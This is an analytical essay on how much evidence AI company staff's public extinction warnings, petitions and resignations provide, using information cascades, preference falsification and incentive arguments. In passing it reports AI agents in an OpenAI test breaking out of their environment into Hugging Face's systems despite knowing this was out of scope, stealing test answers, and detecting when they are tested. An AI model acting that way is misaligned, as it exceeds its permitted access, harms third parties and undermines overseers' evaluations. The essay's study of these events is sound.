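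The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know the technology well, but they seem to have wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network reports that many signatories he talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Samuel Marks, a signatory who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread reproduced by The Code that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the point of the letter. Both could be right, because an employee may want all companies to slow down together but oppose a pause by their own company. In comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", while Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed the liberty of the free world.

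### Signatures without a denominator

Nobody can turn the 1,171 signatures into a percentage of AI company staff who agree. The count depends on three numbers, none of which the organizers published:

signatures = people who saw the statement × share who agreed × share of those who signed

Suppose 10,000 employees saw a statement. If 90% of them agreed with it and 13% of those who agreed were willing to sign, the organizers would collect 1,170 signatures. They would collect the same number if 13% agreed and 90% of those signed. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether 90% of the employees agreed or 13% did.

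This is worse than the problem of non-response in a survey. AI Impacts knows how many researchers it invited and how many gave low probabilities, so a skeptic can calculate how different the non-respondents' views would have to be to change the result. A petition doesn't count the people who disagree with it, so its total can only grow. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and more than 1,300 by September. The 71,390 signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence*, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the petition, are similarly uninformative about public opinion. Even if only one adult in a hundred worldwide agreed with the statement, it would have more than 50 million potential signatories.

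Readers can sometimes work out what share of a group signed a statement by looking at a small group whose members are all known. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the sentence on extinction, while Meta's leaders did not. That share, three companies out of four, is more useful than the total number of names. By 2026 Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that was a different request, so his signature doesn't show that Meta's leaders had changed their minds about extinction.

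Adding the three lists together would also count some people twice. Hinton signed the first two statements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first and third. Even signatories who appear only once may have learned from the same people, so there may be fewer independent opinions than signatories.

### What a signature adds

A signed statement has some advantages over a survey. Readers know who signed it, so they can look up each person's record, employer and earlier opinions. People asked to sign can take days to consider a fixed text and refuse if they dislike a word, while a survey respondent may give a number after a few seconds' thought. And a short list of eminent names is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist worries about extinction, even if many others refused to sign.

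Statements can also create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose staff at two rival companies would each support slowing down if the other company did. Each group might learn privately from an anonymous survey that the other agrees, but could still doubt that the other has seen the results. A public statement signed by both groups removes much of that doubt. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The organizers of the other two statements had the same aim, and AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes the phrase "create common knowledge" from the introduction to the one-sentence 2023 statement.

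Common knowledge helps people coordinate, but it does not make their shared belief more likely to be true. If every signatory had already told an observer their opinion privately, publishing the list would give that observer no further evidence about the danger.

### The warnings of September 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared soon afterward. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

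Two days later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies to Coxon's post about what AI builders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the post that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they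 are building something that could kill everyone.

Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views by Wednesday. That day Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

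These people agreed on less than the headlines implied. Coxon's main claim was about what AI *could* do, which someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept. Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress terrifying but wrote that he didn't know what probability he gave to literal extinction. The replies also weren't a representative sample of staff, since employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to join in. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he thinks a substantial group of lab employees sincerely hold views like Coxon's, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

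### Information cascades

People sometimes agree because each is following those who spoke earlier. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the best-known model of this in 1992 and called the pattern an information cascade.

Several people must decide in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the truth 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The first person can only follow her own evidence. The second also follows his own, because even if it contradicts her verdict, the two cancel out and he may as well trust his own.

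Suppose the first two people both say "dangerous". The third person's evidence points to "safe", but she can infer that the other two had evidence of danger. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so two pieces against one leave the odds at 1.5 to 1 for danger, and she says "dangerous" too. She would have said this whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. He is therefore in the same position she was, and he and everyone after him will also say "dangerous".

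The group can easily be wrong even though everyone in this sequence reasons sensibly. The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they split, the next person starts afresh, so a cascade that forms is wrong in 16 cases out of 52, or about 31%. If 101 people voted secretly on the same evidence, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time.

If ten people in a cascade say "dangerous", an observer has the equivalent of two pieces of evidence, with a joint likelihood ratio of 2.25. That raises a belief from 1% to about 2%, whereas ten independent verdicts would raise it to about 37%. Even when thousands of people in a cascade agree, their agreement may depend on two early impressions, so a little new public evidence can reverse it.

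### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran has a different explanation for sudden agreement. People misrepresent their beliefs because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. Each person will speak honestly only once enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

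Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees privately think AI could kill everyone. One will say so regardless of what others do. A second will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the sixtieth. When the first speaks, the other 59 soon follow. If the first had also waited for someone else to speak, all 60 would have stayed silent, even though their private opinions were the same.

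The 60 speakers in this example report opinions they already held, so they may be much better evidence than 60 people in a cascade. But they may have shared sources or entered the field because of their convictions, so an observer can't treat them as 60 independent experts. Social pressure can also reverse once alarm becomes the accepted view. Some of the other 40 may then keep quiet or pretend to agree, which would make private concern look more widespread than it is.

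### Telling the two apart

Opinions recorded before September are the most useful evidence, because if staff were already concerned before Coxon spoke, a cascade is a weaker explanation for their replies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists earlier estimates from prominent people, including 10% to 20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Hubinger worked on alignment, so he is very unlikely to have formed his view of it in 83 minutes.

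Not every earlier departure counts, though. Tech Brew (2026) described at least four prominent people publicly quitting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because of advertising in ChatGPT. Another, Mrinank Sharma, cited several interconnected crises, only one of which was AI.

Private opinions from before September are better evidence still, because they are less exposed to the pressures Kuran describes. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and kept their names confidential, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They weren't asked for a probability of extinction, but a year later Coxon described the same fear that AI will improve itself faster than people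 can control it.

This evidence counts strongly against a cascade that began in September. It fits preference falsification better, though not perfectly. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks. But by 2026, many people at AI companies had been voicing them for years. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that Coxon, unlike many of his peers, had never spoken publicly about his fears. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, which suggests that staff were franker with one another than with outsiders.

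A simpler explanation for much of what happened may be that old warnings reached a new audience. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. The Hugging Face breach and a series of AI breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Good publicity can explain why so many people spoke in the same week, but not why they believed what they said.

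The agreement may also come from an older cascade, in which staff adopted their views years ago from a few respected colleagues, who had adopted them from a few books. A dated record proves only that someone held an opinion on that date, so an observer would also need to know how each person came to hold it. In the interviews, participants generally said their colleagues thought as they did, as one would expect from either a cascade or shared evidence.

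AI companies could partly settle this by polling their staff anonymously every few months. If the share of staff who privately put the chance of extinction at 10% or more had stayed at 40% while the number of public warnings rose tenfold, preference falsification would be the natural explanation. If that share had jumped from 40% to 70% in a week without any new technical result, a cascade would be more likely. The poll should also ask for reasons, because people in a cascade can mostly cite only what others believe.

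### What staff know

Staff see things that outsiders can't. In September OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models. If the first group is right, the gap between what staff and outsiders know will grow.

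Private information makes an opinion better evidence only if it is relevant to the question. Seeing a new model's test results helps a researcher judge how fast AI is improving and how often it misbehaves. It helps much less in predicting how governments will react or whether humanity could survive an attempted takeover. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He expected competition to force companies to cut corners, a prediction an outsider could also make.

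Marks wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior staff see more confidential results. They may also have joined early because they already believed AI would be powerful and dangerous, and then promoted people who agreed with them. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers with at least 20 years in their field were slightly less worried than the rest. So seniority itself doesn't seem to cause concern, though few of those researchers would have seen what Marks's colleagues had.

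### What staff stand to gain

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and many people suspected that the warnings were advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Serazio (2026) makes a similar charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

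Warnings from AI companies may serve as publicity even when they are sincere. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, thinks that many researchers and executives are sincerely afraid, but that their warnings still display a company's power, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. Investors may value a company more highly because its product sounds dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked less like polished publicity than like signs that companies didn't fully understand their own models.

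Warnings from AI company staff are weaker evidence of danger if some of the staff don't believe what they are saying. Suppose 60% of staff would believe AI is very dangerous if it were, and 30% would believe so if it were not. If all the believers give warnings and nobody else does, a warning from one employee is twice as likely if the danger is real, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Now suppose half of the other staff also give warnings, because it helps the share price. The probability of a warning is then 80% if the danger is real and 65% if it isn't, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

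Proof of sincerity would therefore raise the ratio from 1.2 to 2, but no further, however much the speaker had sacrificed. Raising it above 2 would require evidence that staff are good judges of the danger. Insisting that researchers really are scared answers the charge that their warnings are marketing, but it doesn't show that they judge the danger well.

Coxon's sincerity is well supported. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI as well. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. That is weaker evidence of sincerity because nobody can offer him that trade. Hubinger's post is more convincing than Thomas's because a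 company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to have its head of alignment research announce that it has no plan for aligning its most important future product.

The evidence on executives is more mixed. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Executives may sincerely want a slowdown that binds everyone and still resist rules that bind only them. But if they ask for restraint in public while their lobbyists oppose it, observers should give more weight to the lobbying, because it costs money and has consequences.

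The timing of warnings doesn't help much in telling whether they come from fear or marketing. Executives signed the 2023 statement years before their companies filed to go public, but they needed investors then too. A better test has become possible since Anthropic went public in November. If warnings were mainly for investors, staff should warn less often whenever warnings lower the share price. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is already losing allies in the safety movement, so its warnings have not kept the support of everyone who shares its fears.

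### Lab staff and academics

Field and colleagues' interviews let readers compare people with different knowledge and interests. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven were current research scientists at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Nearly all 25 participants thought AI could in principle come to improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. They disagreed about whether progress would then become explosive. Current company staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by gradually improving existing systems. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of teaching a model to recognize a truly original idea. The split was only partial, since 20 participants ranked automated AI research among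 the worst and most urgent risks, and they must have included at least four of the nine academics.

The interviewees suggested several reasons for the divide. One who had left a leading company said that people inside had watched one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. The more skeptical interviewees noted that companies answer to investors, who reward big promises. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

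If anyone was hiding concern in 2025, it may have been academics more than company staff, who told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of such concerns. Academics' answers to anonymous surveys should therefore be more trustworthy than what they say at conferences.

The four former employees are a useful test because they had inside knowledge of a company but no longer depended on it for a salary. If knowledge explained the divide between current staff and academics, the former employees' views should resemble those of current staff, whereas if financial interest explained it, they should be closer to the academics' views. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed. Four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have kept their shares, but a survey of several hundred former employees could settle it.

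The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but they can't show how common each view is. Ten of the 25 interviewees were found through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven had written about subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues sought out contrarians and make no claim about consensus, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for researchers in general. Field worked out the categories alone and used Anthropic's Claude to sort the interviewees' positions, and no second person checked how consistently the categories were applied.

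### Outsiders with inside access

An observer would ideally hear from people who have seen the confidential evidence but own no shares. In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. The evaluators are supposed to check that the company follows its own safety measures, report incidents and test models' alignment during training. If they publish what they find, outsiders can check claims such as Coxon's about models that detect they are being tested.

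Outsiders have already supplied some evidence about the Hugging Face breach. Nolan reported in July that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI realized that its own tests had caused it. A reader's comment on Interconnects quotes a report by METR and Redwood, both outside OpenAI. They found that the AI agents knew the hacking was out of scope and sometimes hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them.

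These findings support Marks's statement that nobody had asked the models to attack a real company, and they make it hard to dismiss the breach as a publicity stunt. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a model needs far less ability to steal the answers to a test than to defeat everybody who tries to stop it.

The weight that reports from inside Anthropic deserve will depend on who picks the evaluators and whether the company can edit or block what they write. Evaluators are much more credible if they are willing to contradict the company's account, since one who always endorsed it would add nothing.

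Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' judgment of any material that stayed confidential. People who choose to test AI for dangers may also have been more worried than most researchers to begin with. Anthropic could address both objections by giving the same access to a second team, chosen by someone else and including researchers who doubt that AI could cause extinction. If the two teams wrote their reports separately and still agreed, outsiders would have much better evidence than another thousand signatures would provide.
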